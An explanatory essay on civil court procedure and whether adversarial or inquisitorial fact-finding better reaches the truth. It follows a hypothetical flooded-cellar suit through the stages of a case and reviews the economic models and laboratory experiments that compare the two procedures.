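# Court procedure as a model for truth-seeking discussion

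## What happens to a dispute in a civil court?

Civil courts decide disputes between people, companies and public bodies over matters such as broken contracts, debts and injuries. Criminal courts try people whom the state accuses of an offence. A civil court has to settle what happened as well as what the law is, and in English-speaking countries it depends on the two sides for its information. Each side collects and presents evidence and attacks the other's, and a neutral adjudicator, who may be a judge, a jury or an arbitrator, decides between them. Lawyers call this adversarial procedure. Each side usually has an advocate, whose task is to make the best case for that side, whatever the advocate believes.

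Under inquisitorial procedure, the person who decides the case also directs the investigation and questions the witnesses. Lawyers associate it with continental Europe and the many countries that modelled their law on continental codes. Most real systems are mixtures. Huang (2003), in *Introducing Discovery into Civil Law*, traces how judges in the English tradition have moved from a passive role to an active one, and treats "party presentation" as a basic principle of continental civil suits too. Japan's civil procedure follows the continental pattern, but its 1996 code added a general duty to produce documents and a system for the parties to send each other written questions. French investigating magistrates handle only criminal cases, and only a small share of them.

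Various people have proposed using the courts' adversarial procedure for scientific controversies, public questions and online arguments. Whether that could work depends on what the procedure does to a disagreement at each step. This is easiest to see in a single case.

Suppose a builder lays a new drain beside a house in March. In October, on the night of a heavy storm, the cellar floods. The homeowner says the builder laid the pipe badly, and she wants $90,000 for repairs and ruined belongings. The builder blames the storm. The two live in different states, so a US federal court can hear the case, although most American suits of this kind go to state courts.

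### Complaint and answer

The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure govern the suit. Rule 1 gives their purpose as the "just, speedy, and inexpensive determination" of every case (House Committee on the Judiciary, *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, 2022). The rule does not list truth as a goal, though it is hard to see how a decision could be just if it got the facts wrong.

The suit opens with the pleadings, the documents in which each side states what it claims, admits and denies. The homeowner files the first one, the complaint. Under the rules in the University of Iowa's *Title III. Pleadings and Motions (Rules 7-16)*, she must give a short and plain statement of her claim, name the remedy she wants, and set out her allegations in numbered paragraphs, each covering a single set of circumstances as far as practical. She or her lawyer must sign the complaint, certifying after a reasonable inquiry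 that evidence supports the factual allegations or probably will after further investigation. If the complaint is too vague to answer, the builder can ask the court to order a clearer one.

The builder normally has 21 days to reply with an answer. For each allegation he can admit it, deny it, or state that he does not know enough to form a belief, which has the effect of a denial. Where an allegation is partly true he must admit the true part. If he passes over an allegation in silence he has admitted it, unless it concerns the amount of damages. The exchange might look like this:

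| The homeowner alleges | The builder answers | Still in dispute? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The builder laid the drain in March. | Admits | No |
| 2. The cellar flooded on the night of 12 October. | Admits | No |
| 3. The pipe slopes too gently to carry water away. | Denies: the slope matches the drawings | Yes |
| 4. The gentle slope caused the flood. | Denies: the storm would have overwhelmed any household drain | Yes |
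| 5. The water ruined a boiler and stored furniture. | Does not know | Yes |
| 6. The loss comes to $90,000. | Gives no answer | Yes, because silence does not admit an amount |

Two of the six allegations are no longer in dispute, though no one has produced a document yet. The parties also cannot now argue about something vaguer, such as whether the builder is bad at his job.

In an American answer, the builder could simply write "denied" against paragraphs 3 and 4. The Ministry of Justice's *Part 16*, which sets out the English rules on pleadings, requires a defendant to give his reasons for each denial and to state any different version of events he means to put forward. Littleton Chambers (2020), a group of London barristers, reported an appeal ruling that a defendant may reply "not admitted" only when he is in fact unable to admit or deny the allegation, although he need not ask third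 parties to find out. An English homeowner therefore learns about the storm defence at once, while an American one may have to find it out for herself.

Pleadings don't reliably show what the parties believe. American rules let a party plead inconsistent defences, so the builder may claim that the drain worked perfectly and, alternatively, that the homeowner let leaves block it. As a modest check, his denials must be warranted by the evidence or reasonably based on belief or a lack of information, and a court can penalise him if they are not. If the homeowner asks for a penalty, he can avoid it by withdrawing the statement within 21 days of receiving her motion.

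The pleadings can also widen the dispute. If the homeowner never paid the last invoice for the drain, the builder generally has to bring that claim in the same suit, because it arises from the same transaction. He may also bring in the firm that supplied the pipe if he thinks it should bear the loss. But the exchange soon ends. In the federal courts, the homeowner replies to the answer only if the court orders a reply. In England, under the Ministry of Justice rules, nobody may file a pleading after the reply without the court's permission.

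If the builder ignores the complaint, the homeowner can ask for a default judgment, which the University of Iowa's *Title VII. Judgment (Rules 54-63)* covers. The court may require evidence first, for instance to set the damages, but she can win without anyone examining the drain.

### Disclosure

Next, each side must give the other relevant material before trial, a duty called disclosure, or discovery in the United States. The parties first confer and must try in good faith to agree on a plan. The University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* requires each side, within 14 days of that conference, to name the people and provide or describe the documents it may use to support its own case, without waiting for a request. Neither side can withhold this information because the other has not yet complied.

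Suppose the builder kept a site notebook, and an entry for March reads "slope shallow at the corner, ran out of time". He will not use that entry to support his case, so the automatic duty does not cover it, and the homeowner has to ask for it. She can ask for any material that is relevant to a claim or defence, even if the court would not later accept it as evidence, as long as no privilege protects it and the request is proportionate to what is at stake. The builder or his lawyer must sign the response to certify that it is consistent with the rules, and the builder must correct it if he later learns that it was materially incomplete. In England, if the court ordered standard disclosure, he would have to list the notebook without being asked, because that duty covers documents that harm the case of the party who holds them.

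CALI's *Exercise Seven*, from a set of teaching exercises on civil procedure, explains that the purpose of all this is to make it harder to withhold information from an opponent or surprise them at trial. Part of the disagreement between the builder and the homeowner may have arisen simply because the builder knew what he had written in March and the homeowner did not, but now they are arguing over the same papers.

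Disclosure has limits that a neutral investigator would not accept. A party ordinarily cannot obtain the notes that the other side's lawyer makes in preparing the case, or the opinions of an expert whom the other side consults but decides not to call as a witness. If an engineer told the builder that the drain was badly laid, the builder could hire another engineer, and the homeowner could learn what the first one thought only in exceptional circumstances. Federal judges must also cut back repetitive or excessive demands for material even if neither party objects, which is one of the ways American procedure has given judges a more directive role.

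### Expert reports

The homeowner hires a drainage engineer and the builder hires a hydrologist. A hired expert who will testify in a federal court must first write and sign a report. It must contain every opinion the expert will express, the reasons for each, and the facts or data the expert considered. It must also list the expert's publications from the previous ten years and testimony in other cases from the previous four, and state the expert's fee. Unless the court sets another date, the other side must receive the report at least 90 days before trial. That side then has 30 days to serve its own report, which may only contradict or rebut the first on the same subject. Each side may question the other's expert under oath after the expert's report has been provided.

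Here the procedure forces the experts to respond to each other's evidence, which people seldom do in ordinary argument. The engineer has to support her claim that the drain was inadequate with measurements, and the hydrologist has to say what is wrong with them or leave them undisputed. Suppose both experts measure the pipe and find a drop of one metre in every 200, where the drawings called for one in every 80. The hydrologist accepts the figure but argues that it makes no difference, because so much rain fell in two hours that a pipe with the correct slope would also have backed up.

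In both countries the parties usually choose and pay their experts. But in England an expert's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to the side that pays them, and the court can direct the parties to share one expert.

### Summary judgment

Either party may now ask the court to decide all or part of the case without a trial. That party must show that there is no "genuine dispute as to any material fact" and that the law entitles it to win. A material fact is one that could affect the result.

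The homeowner makes the request. She has to cite particular parts of the record, which is the evidence and argument that the parties have properly put before the adjudicator. Her complaint alone is not enough. She cites the notebook and both experts' measurements. If the builder kept insisting that the slope was correct but cited nothing, the court could treat the point as undisputed. He can cite the hydrologist's report on the cause of the flood, so the court will not give her judgment on the whole claim. It can still order that the slope be treated as an established fact for the rest of the case.

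The homeowner first claimed that the builder's drain had flooded the cellar. Now the parties dispute only whether a drain with the correct slope would have kept the water out that night, and how large the loss was. Neither would have framed the dispute that way in October, because the builder would not have conceded that the slope was wrong and the homeowner would not have thought to ask about a drain that nobody built.

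The same procedure can also work against a claimant. If she had no evidence that a steeper pipe would have helped, the builder could win at this stage, even if he had done the work badly.

### Trial, judgment and appeal

At least 30 days before a federal trial, each side lists its witnesses and exhibits, except those meant only to discredit a witness. The other side then has 14 days to object, and it loses most objections that it does not raise in time. At trial, the advocates question the witnesses in a fixed order and under rules about which evidence is allowed. The adjudicator who then decides the facts is called the fact-finder, and the homeowner must persuade the fact-finder that her account is more likely true than not.

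American parties can often insist on a jury, while English civil cases almost always go to a judge alone. A federal judge who tries a case without a jury must state findings of fact and conclusions of law. In the cellar case, the judge would have to say how much rain fell, what a correct pipe could have carried and which expert was more convincing, and a reader could check the reasoning. A jury may return a general verdict, which states only who won and perhaps a sum of money. The court can get somewhat more detail by giving the jurors written questions, but they still don't have to explain their answers.

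The loser can appeal, though in England ordinarily only with permission. The appeal judges work from the record, look for errors of law or procedure, and generally defer to the fact-finder on who did what. They overturn the result only if an error affected someone's substantial rights. Under the federal rules, a party who finds new evidence can ask the court to reopen the judgment, but only within a year of the judgment and only if reasonable diligence would not have turned up the evidence in time to seek a new trial. If a neighbour comes forward in the third year with a rain gauge and a careful diary, the judgment will ordinarily stand, because courts accept some wrong answers so that disputes can end.

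In the US federal courts, the winner normally recovers costs but not lawyers' fees, which are by far the larger expense. In England, the loser usually pays a good part of the winner's legal fees, so a builder with a weak defence has a stronger reason to give up early than he would in the US.

### How few cases reach trial

Very few civil suits reach trial. The federal district courts closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to 30 September 2025, and 1,681 of them, or 0.4%, reached trial, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit and Action Taken*. Juries heard 1,182 of those. One category of personal injury cases lowers the share, with only 115 trials in 162,125 cases, but without it the share is still only about 0.6%. In the contract category that would probably include the flooded cellar suit, it is 1.7%. The overall share was 4.3% in 1990,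 according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*. The number of trials has also fallen, from 9,263 that year, so the decline is not just due to more suits.

In England and Wales, the county courts received 1,938,000 claims in 2025. Defendants contested 279,000, and 54,000 went to trial, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026). There was roughly one trial for every 36 claims, or one for every five contested claims, and about three-quarters of the trials in the last quarter of the year were small claims. Default judgments made up 93% of all judgments in 2025. The figures for April to June 2026 were similar. Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026) reported 571,250 new claims, and the Law Gazette (2026) reported 12,000 trials. Larger claims that went to trial took a median of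 55.9 weeks. The English and American percentages are not comparable, because the English courts handle a large number of small debts and the federal courts hear only a small part of American litigation.

Almost no dispute reaches trial, the part of the procedure that everyone pictures. Some of the other cases end because the pleadings or documents showed both sides the likely result, so they didn't need a trial to find it out. Others end because someone ran out of money or never replied, and nobody learned anything about the facts in dispute. The official tables do not separate these two groups. They show only that 60,674 of the federal cases ended with no court action and another 318,461 ended before pretrial conferences.

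### The same quarrel in a forum thread

Suppose the homeowner had posted her complaint on a home-repair forum instead. There would be no paragraph 3 for the builder to admit or deny. He could ignore the thread, or talk about the storm and never mention the slope. Someone might ask how steep the pipe is and get no answer because the others are arguing about whether builders in general are honest. One person might defend a claim that another had already dropped. Nobody would have to produce a notebook. Nobody would have the job of deciding the dispute either, so the thread would stop when people lost interest, and the last person to post might appear to have won.

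Unlike a lawsuit, an online thread is free, any passing expert can join in, and new evidence is welcome even years later. But people miss four things in online argument that courts have long had rules for: a fixed question, a duty to answer it, an end, and a person who decides. In *american jury, to ivygate* (2008), a message he circulated, the Harvard law professor Charles Nesson imagined the internet as a jury that needed "questions soundly framed" and an established form for handling differences. He looked for that form in the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. *Valuing A Space Between*, a 2021 master's thesis, proposed litigation, including its staff roles, as a model for political discussion, with climate policy as its worked example.

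Lawyers are wary of moving procedures even from one court system to another. Kevin Clermont, who wrote the foreword to Huang's book, argues that the parts of a procedure depend on each other and on the institutions around them. His example is American discovery, which goes together with brief pleadings and a diminished role for the trial. A forum that borrowed the builder's duty to answer would face a similar difficulty, because that duty depends on the court's power to enter a default judgment, which could cost the builder $90,000 if he didn't answer paragraph 3.

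## Do two partisans find the truth better than one neutral investigator?

In the flooded cellar suit, two people who each wanted to win did all the investigating. Under inquisitorial procedure, the judge would have done much of that work by reading a file on the case, choosing the drainage expert and questioning the builder before either lawyer did. A judge has no reason to hide the builder's notebook, or to hire a second engineer because the first gave an unwelcome answer. Yet lawyers in English-speaking countries have long argued that two partisans get closer to the truth, and since the 1980s economists have tried to work out when that could be true. Psychologists and economists have also tested the two procedures on students, with mixed results.

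### A theory formed too early

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave the best-known argument for partisans. A lone investigator needs a starting point, so he forms a theory of the case early and interprets everything else in light of it. Fuller called this a tendency to "judge too swiftly in terms of the familiar". Two advocates keep the question open longer because neither will drop a favourable explanation before the fact-finder has heard it in full.

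Damaska (1975), in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, compared the two ways of questioning witnesses and accepted much of this. A judge cannot ask useful questions without knowing something about the case, so continental judges receive a file beforehand. The judge forms a tentative theory from the file, chooses questions with it in mind, and may take in answers that fit the theory more readily than answers that don't. Most judges know about this danger, which reduces but does not eliminate it.

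But Damaska thought that lawyers seldom considered the drawbacks of leaving the questions to the parties. Both parties may prefer to leave something out. A witness who answers only narrow questions never tells the whole story. A lawyer who prepares a witness can change what she remembers without either of them noticing, because she fills the gaps with what the lawyer seems to expect and later recalls the additions as things she saw. Cross-examination, in which a lawyer questions the other side's witness, can make an honest witness look unreliable. And a passive fact-finder may never get to ask the question that would have cleared things up. Damaska guessed that inquisitorial trials produce somewhat more information overall, though it might be less reliable.

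### What a fact-finder can learn from silence

The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that partisans who hide information may not fool a sceptical judge. This weakens what seems an obvious objection to relying on partisans.

Suppose the builder had a rain gauge on the night of the flood, with readings from 1, a shower, to 5, a storm that no household drain could handle. He can withhold the reading but cannot forge it. If it was 5, he will show it, so a judge who sees no reading knows that it was 4 or less. A builder with a 4 then does better to show it than to let the judge suppose something lower, and the same reasoning applies next to a builder with a 3, and then to one with a 2. Only a builder with a 1 gains nothing by showing it, so the judge can treat silence as a 1.

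With two opposed parties, the judge does not need to be this clever. If the homeowner also knows the reading, she will show it when it is low, and the builder will show it when it is high. Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica summarise the general result. If, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known, then all the information is disclosed in the only equilibrium, meaning a state in which nobody could do better by changing strategy.

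This reasoning fails if the builder may not have owned a gauge. His silence could then mean that he has nothing to show, and a judge who always punished silence would punish honest ignorance. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998), Hyun Song Shin compared two self-interested parties with an arbitrator who investigates and is, on average, as well informed as they are. He found that the adversarial procedure was still strictly better because of the burden of proof, the rule that determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle the question. The arbitrator can place that burden on the side that was more likely to have proof.

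In a simplified example, there is a 50% chance that the builder's work caused the flood. Because the builder did the work, he has a 90% chance of holding proof of what happened, whichever side it favors. The homeowner has a 30% chance. Each produces proof only if it helps their own side.

Both sides produce nothing 10% of the time if the builder is blameless and 70% of the time if he is to blame. Silence is therefore seven times as likely if he is to blame (a likelihood ratio of 7). A fact-finder who rules against the builder whenever both sides are silent will be wrong in only 5% of all cases. A neutral investigator with a 60% chance of finding proof, the average of 90% and 30%, has to guess in 40% of cases and gets half of those wrong, so the error rate is 20%.

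If the homeowner and the builder each had a 60% chance of holding proof, the adversarial error rate would also be 20%. The advantage in this example exists only because one side knows much more than the other and the fact-finder knows which side that is. In an earlier draft, Shin (1997) described the same effect as increasing returns, meaning that each improvement in a party's information helps more than the last. Improvements in the arbitrator's information do not have increasing returns.

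### Paying people to search

Somebody also has to look for the evidence. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) considered an employer who can see the decision but not how hard anyone worked to reach it.

Suppose there may be evidence for the homeowner, the builder, both or neither. Looking for either side's evidence takes $1,000 worth of work and succeeds 30% of the time. If evidence turns up for only one side, that side wins. If it turns up for both or neither, the court splits the loss.

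It is hard to set pay that gives one neutral investigator a reason to search for evidence on both sides. When the court splits the loss, nobody can tell whether he found strong evidence for both sides or did not search at all. Suppose he is paid only when there is a clear winner. One search gives him a 30% chance of payment, and both searches give him 42%, because evidence for one side sometimes cancels what he found for the other. The second search adds only 12 percentage points, so the payment has to be about $8,300 to justify the $1,000 of extra work. On average he then earns $3,500 for $2,000 worth of work.

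Two advocates, each paid only for winning, are cheaper than one neutral investigator. Each has a 21% chance of winning by searching and no chance otherwise, so a payment of about $4,800 for a win is enough to make them search. Together they earn $2,000 on average for $2,000 worth of work. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no payment based on the outcome would persuade the neutral investigator to do the second search.

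*Partisan Advocates*, a later paper on the same problem, finds that partisan agents still cost less to hire than impartial ones when their pay can depend on the information they hand over, rather than only on the decision. But the argument applies mainly to people who investigate for the money and whom nobody can supervise. A judge who cares about getting the answer right, or about what the appeal judges will think, needs less financial incentive to investigate.

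### The most favourable evidence or the average

The arguments so far are about getting evidence to the court. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, asked how accurate the court's decision is once it has the evidence. In their model, an adversarial court uses the most favourable piece of evidence each side can produce, while a neutral court uses the average of a sample. They found that neither approach is always more accurate.

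Suppose the true cost of repairing the cellar is $50,000, and ten contractors give estimates that are equally likely to fall anywhere between nothing and $100,000. The homeowner shows the court the highest and the builder shows it the lowest, and the court takes the midpoint. A neutral investigator would average all ten. To compare them, statisticians use the variance, which is the average squared distance from the truth when the errors have no consistent direction. If $100,000 counts as 1, the variances for *n* estimates are:

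- midpoint of the highest and lowest: 1 / (2(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)), which is 1/264 for ten estimates
- average of them all: 1 / (12*n*), which is 1/120 for ten estimates

The adversarial court does better, with a typical error of about $6,200 against the neutral investigator's $9,100. It does so even though it sees only two estimates, both chosen by people who wanted to mislead it. This works because the estimates must fall between $0 and $100,000, and the truth is halfway between those limits. The highest and lowest of ten estimates usually lie close to the limits, and the other eight add no information about where the limits are.

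Few real sources of evidence have hard limits. If the estimates follow a bell curve, the result reverses and the average is more accurate. Its variance is 0.10 times that of a single estimate, while the midpoint's is about 0.19 times. With heavy tails, meaning that wild errors are fairly common, the midpoint does much worse. If one contractor misplaces a digit and quotes $500,000, the average of the ten comes to about $95,000 but the midpoint comes to about $255,000. For some heavy-tailed distributions, the midpoint never settles on a value however many estimates are collected, because a larger set contains more extreme errors. The adversarial court then depends on the builder being able to expose the mistake.

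The midpoint is also reliable only if both sides searched equally hard. Suppose the homeowner collects 18 estimates and the builder can afford two. Her highest will average about $94,700 and his lowest about $33,300. The midpoint is $64,000, which is $14,000 too high, while the average of all 20 estimates would be right on average. A fact-finder who knew how many estimates each side had collected could correct for the difference. But American parties usually don't have to disclose experts they consulted and did not call, so the fact-finder may see one expert on each side and not know how many others there were.

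Two opponents are unlikely to investigate equally if investigating costs one of them more. *Information gatekeepers* models two opponents who pay to collect public information that may sway a decision-maker, and tests the model in a laboratory. When the cost rises for one opponent, that opponent collects less and the other collects more. The laboratory subjects behaved much as predicted, though they made mistakes about 15% of the time. Differences in wealth can also make effort unequal. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, calculated that adversarial procedure always costs society less for a given level of justice. They still concluded that inquisitorial procedure may be better, because the state can choose how much to spend on it, whereas the parties' own means largely determine how much they can spend investigating.

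### Two readings of the same evidence

Sometimes both sides have all the evidence and disagree about what it means, as the engineer and the hydrologist did about the drain. *Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models this as a contest in which each side proposes an interpretation and the court picks the one that seems more likely to have produced the evidence. A more extreme interpretation gains its side more if the court picks it, but the court is less likely to do so.

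If the court could always tell which reading was more likely, neither side would exaggerate. If the homeowner exaggerated, the builder could win with a reading that was more plausible and better for him. Both sides would end up proposing the best available reading, and the court would reach the same answer as a competent neutral expert.

Real courts make mistakes, so each side can gain by exaggerating somewhat. In one worked example, rescaled so that damages run from $0 to $100,000, the evidence consists of two observations, at $20,000 and $50,000. The best reading of this evidence is $34,900, but the claimant argues for $50,700 and the defendant for $25,300. The claimant wins 43% of the time, so the average award is $36,200.

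The average award is close to the best reading and slightly favours the side with the weaker evidence. That side does best by taking the more extreme position and also arguing that the evidence is too scattered to show much, which Froeb and colleagues call an "obfuscation strategy". But the court picks one of the two claims, so each actual award is either $9,600 too low or $15,800 too high. Both the bias and the spread shrink as more evidence comes in, or as the court gets better at telling a likely reading from an unlikely one, so hearing two hired hydrologists works poorly when the panel cannot follow the hydrology.

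### Student judges with a prior bias

The psychologist John Thibaut, the law professor Laurens Walker and their student Allan Lind tested Fuller's claim in 1972. College students acted as judges and decided whether a man who had used force against an attacker in a tavern fight had lawfully defended himself. They heard 50 short factual statements, 25 favouring each side. Some judges heard one person read all 50. The others heard a student at a table marked "prosecution" read the damaging statements and another at a table marked "defense" read the favourable ones. Before the case, the researchers had made half of the judges expect guilt by reading them similar cases in which the conduct was mostly unlawful.

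The number of readers made no significant difference to the judges without this preparation, but significantly more of the biased judges voted for guilt when they heard a single reader than when they heard two opposed readers. Hearing both sides from different readers partly protected the biased judges from their own expectations, as Fuller would have predicted.

Damaska accepted the result but thought that the researchers had "promised one thing and delivered another". The judges received finished statements of fact, so they did not have to work out what had happened from conflicting witnesses. They sat passively under both procedures, although the main feature of inquisitorial procedure is that the judge asks the questions. Because the statements were evenly balanced, there was no right answer, so the judges who followed their bias were not necessarily wrong. He thought the experiment showed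 only that in a close case two opposing summaries of agreed facts counteract an expectation of guilt better than one summary does.

Diamond and Zeisel (1977), in a *Book Review* of the volume that collected these experiments, offered a further explanation, that people may discount what a partisan tells them but be less wary of a neutral presenter. The reviewers also thought the comparison exaggerated a moderate difference between European and American procedure. In European courts the lawyers suggest most of the evidence and may question witnesses after the judge has finished, and some American judges control a case firmly.

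### What advocates find and what they pass on

A year later, in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) studied the lawyers' role. In their experiment, 104 first-year law students worked on a similar case, in which a man had stabbed a friend with a piece of glass. The students bought facts in five rounds with points they believed were partly worth money, and each additional fact cost more than the last. They then chose which facts to send to the judge.

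Half of the students acted as advocates, and their pay supposedly depended partly on winning. The researchers told the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. They also told each student which kind of opponent to expect, and arranged for 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts to favour the student's side.

Advocates bought significantly more facts than the neutral students only when 25% of the facts were favourable. In that condition they bought 24.5 to 27.5 facts each, compared with 19.0 to 21.5 for the neutral students. Advocates then passed on almost nothing that hurt their clients. They averaged between 0.81 and 0.97 on an index where 1 means the greatest possible distortion, while the neutral students stayed below 0.15.

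The researchers then combined students into pairs to see what the judge would have received from both sides together:

| Who presented the case | Share of the facts found that favoured the named party | Share of the facts sent to the judge that favoured that party |
|---|---|---|
| Two neutral students | 50% for either party | About 50% |
| Two neutral students | 25% for the weaker party | About 25% |
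| Two advocates | 50% for either party | About 50% |
| Two advocates | 25% for the weaker party | About 36% |
| One advocate, one neutral student | 50% for the advocate's client | 60% |
| One advocate, one neutral student | 25% for the advocate's client | About 33% |
| One advocate, one neutral student | 75% for the advocate's client | 88% |

The 36% comes almost entirely from the difference in effort. When facing another advocate, a student with a weak case bought 27.5 facts on average, about seven of them favourable. A student with a strong case bought 17, about 13 of them favourable. If each sends only the favourable facts, the judge gets seven from the weak side and 13 from the strong side, so 35% of the facts favour the weak side. If both had bought the same number, the judge would have seen the true proportion, 25%. The omissions of two advocates who each hide everything unfavourable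 can cancel out, but only if both search equally hard.

Lind and colleagues saw some value in the extra help for the weaker side. The first facts found may be unrepresentative, and an advocate who keeps looking can correct for that, while two neutral students pass on whatever imbalance they found. But Lind and colleagues acknowledged that if the first facts were representative, the stronger side's case will look weaker than it is. The model of competing interpretations has a similar bias, although there the weaker side gains by exaggerating what the evidence means.

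Diamond and Zeisel doubted that practising lawyers would behave like this. Each student had only one case, whereas a lawyer with 50 might settle an unpromising one and work on the others. The experiment also had no judge deciding the case, so it cannot show which arrangement produces correct verdicts more often.

The pairs with only one advocate were more biased than either of the others. They favoured that advocate's client whether the client's case was weak, even or strong. Informal discussions often have this form, with one determined partisan among people who are trying to be fair.

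### When one side knows what the other is hiding

Michael Block and colleagues measured accuracy directly in a laboratory experiment in 2000. The party who deserved to lose, whom they called "Mr. Wrong", held private information that would discredit him. In the inquisitorial version, a referee controlled both the questioning and the decision. In the adversarial version, the referee stayed passive until the end, and the two parties did all the fact-finding themselves.

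The inquisitorial procedure brought out more of the truth and produced more accurate decisions when the deserving party had no idea what Mr. Wrong was hiding. The adversarial procedure did better on both counts when the deserving party had a clue to it. In the cellar case, the homeowner will press hard for the site notebook if she saw the builder writing in it. If she has never heard of it, a judge who asks the builder to describe the whole job from the beginning may be more likely to uncover it.

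Much of the disclosure process exists to provide such clues. People who copy a trial's opposing speeches but not its disclosure are therefore using the adversarial procedure in the condition where it did worse.

Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, used data from the same research to study cases in which the decisive facts never came out, where Shin's argument about silence should matter most. The deciders did not reason as Shin had assumed. Inquisitorial decisions were more accurate, and adversarial deciders were more inclined to divide the money equally. In the earlier example, a fact-finder who split the loss whenever both sides were silent would be ignoring a likelihood ratio of seven.

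Cheryl Boudreau and Mathew McCubbins got a more encouraging result for partisans in 2008. They tested whether competition between two expert witnesses would lead the experts to tell the truth and the jurors to trust them. Competition produced enough truthful statements to improve the jurors' decisions, and the improvement was larger when the experts faced a penalty for lying or the threat of a check on their statements. This supports using opposed experts who can be penalized or checked, but it doesn't show that they are better than one neutral expert.

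### The cost of the contest

Partisans also have a reason to keep spending as long as the other side does. Economists sometimes treat a trial as an auction in which both bidders pay, whoever wins. In one such model, each party chooses how much to spend and the bigger spender wins, except that the judge's own inquiry gives the party in the right a head start. The size of the head start represents the judge's weight in fact-finding, which is zero in a purely adversarial trial.

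If *S* is the amount at stake and *w* is the judge's weight, the parties together are expected to spend *S* − *w*. With *t* standing for *w*/*S*, the party in the right wins with probability *t* + (1 − *t*)²/2. For a stake of 100:

| Judge's weight | Expected total spending | Chance that the party in the right wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50% |
| 20 | 80 | 52% |
| 60 | 40 | 68% |
| 70 | 30 | 74.5% |

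In the purely adversarial case, the parties spend the whole value of the dispute and the result is no better than a coin toss. This depends on two strong assumptions. One is that being right does not make evidence easier to find, so money works equally well for both sides. The other is that the judge's inquiry always favors the party in the right. If the judge has settled on the wrong theory, as Fuller feared, the head start goes to the wrong party, and with a weight of 60 the party in the right wins only 32% of the time.

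A laboratory test of the model had 234 students in Lausanne play doctors and patients in a malpractice dispute over 100 units. A weight of 20 represented adversarial procedure and a weight of 70 represented inquisitorial procedure. When the players could not settle, each spent an average of 53.1 units in the adversarial version, so two opponents together spent about 106 units, more than the amount in dispute. In the inquisitorial version, each spent an average of 40.6. The model had predicted 40 units per player in the adversarial version and 15 in the inquisitorial one.

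Spending was even higher when players could settle but failed to, at 74.6 units each in the adversarial version and 50.9 in the inquisitorial, perhaps because the toughest negotiators were the ones left. The prospect of an expensive trial may have encouraged settlement, since 51.0% of adversarial pairs settled, compared with 43.5% of inquisitorial pairs. The careful doctors, who deserved to win, won more often in the inquisitorial version, but the researchers had written its rules to give them a larger head start. The students' choices provided evidence on spending and made adversarial verdicts more accurate than the model predicted, partly because patients with weak cases spent less than they should have.

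In *A Comparative Law Experiment*, Murray (1998) compared the time and money required to try the same mock car accident claim under two procedures. His students at Harvard Law School tried it under American procedure, with a jury, and under German procedure, with judges who led the questioning and appointed the medical expert. Both courts awarded $10,000 and found the injured passenger 20% at fault for not wearing a seat belt. The American lawyers spent a total of 64.5 hours on the case, including 39.5 preparing for trial, while the German-style lawyers spent 19.2. The judge's time rose from 4.8 hours under American procedure to 5.7 under German procedure. Using assumed fees and some estimated hours, Murray put the parties' costs at $6,258 under American procedure and $1,352 under German procedure. One simple case with matching results cannot show which procedure is more accurate in general,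 and Murray did not claim that it could.

People may be willing to pay more for a procedure they like. In the experiments that Diamond and Zeisel reviewed, students in the United States, England, France and Germany all preferred the adversarial procedure. But Sevier (2014), in *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff*, found that people's views of how much truth and justice an adversarial system provides changed sharply depending on who won, while their views of an inquisitorial system did not.

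### Where each procedure does better

Damaska proposed an experiment that would have tested accuracy more realistically. Witnesses would watch a film of a crime, and fact-finders would then try to establish what it showed. In some trials the fact-finder would question the witnesses, and in others two skilled lawyers would prepare and examine them. The researchers could check every finding against the film. None of the experiments above combined live witnesses, skilled questioners and a known answer, so any conclusion about real courts has to rely partly on the models.

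On that evidence, adversarial procedure is better when the parties know far more than an outsider could find out, each has some idea of what the other is hiding, and both can afford to look for it. It also needs a fact-finder who can tell a strong argument from a weak one. Inquisitorial procedure is better when one side has much more money, when the deserving side does not know what to ask for, or when the evidence consists of many noisy measurements that need averaging. It needs an investigator who works hard despite having no stake in the result and can give up a first theory.

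These conditions can differ within one dispute. In the cellar case, partisans are well placed to investigate the slope of the pipe, because the builder knows what he did, the homeowner has a strong reason to find out, and disclosure lets her ask. The repair bill is better left to one neutral surveyor, who can collect ten estimates and report them all, including the one with the misplaced digit. English courts can divide the work this way by letting the parties contest what happened while directing them to share one expert on the cost.

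## Which evidence should be kept from the person who decides?

Both sides in the flooded cellar suit now have their evidence, but the fact-finder might not see all of it. Courts in English-speaking countries have rules of admissibility that determine which evidence the fact-finder may consider, and a judge can exclude evidence that both sides agree is genuine. This is odd in a procedure meant to find out what happened, because a person who reasons well should never expect to do worse by looking at more evidence, if looking takes no time, effort or money.

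### Free evidence

The British statistician I. J. Good proved a result of this kind in 1967. Suppose a fact-finder thinks there is a 30% chance that the builder's work caused the flood. She would rule for the builder and expect to be right 70% of the time. Someone then offers her a free camera inspection of the pipe. The camera would show standing water 90% of the time if the builder's work caused the flood and 20% of the time if it did not. If she rules for the homeowner when there is water and for the builder when there is none, she can expect to be right 83% of the time.

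The general proof is short. After each possible finding *e*, the reasoner picks the decision *a* that then has the highest expected utility (EU). By her own probabilities, this cannot be worse than keeping the decision she would have made without looking. Averaging over all the possible findings gives:

average of [highest EU(*a*, given *e*)] ≥ highest [average of EU(*a*, given *e*)]

The right-hand side is the value of deciding now. Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence* (2024) identifies a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as another forerunner. Taroni, of the School of Criminal Justice in Lausanne, applies the same principle to law and argues that a court should consider all available evidence, subject to cost.

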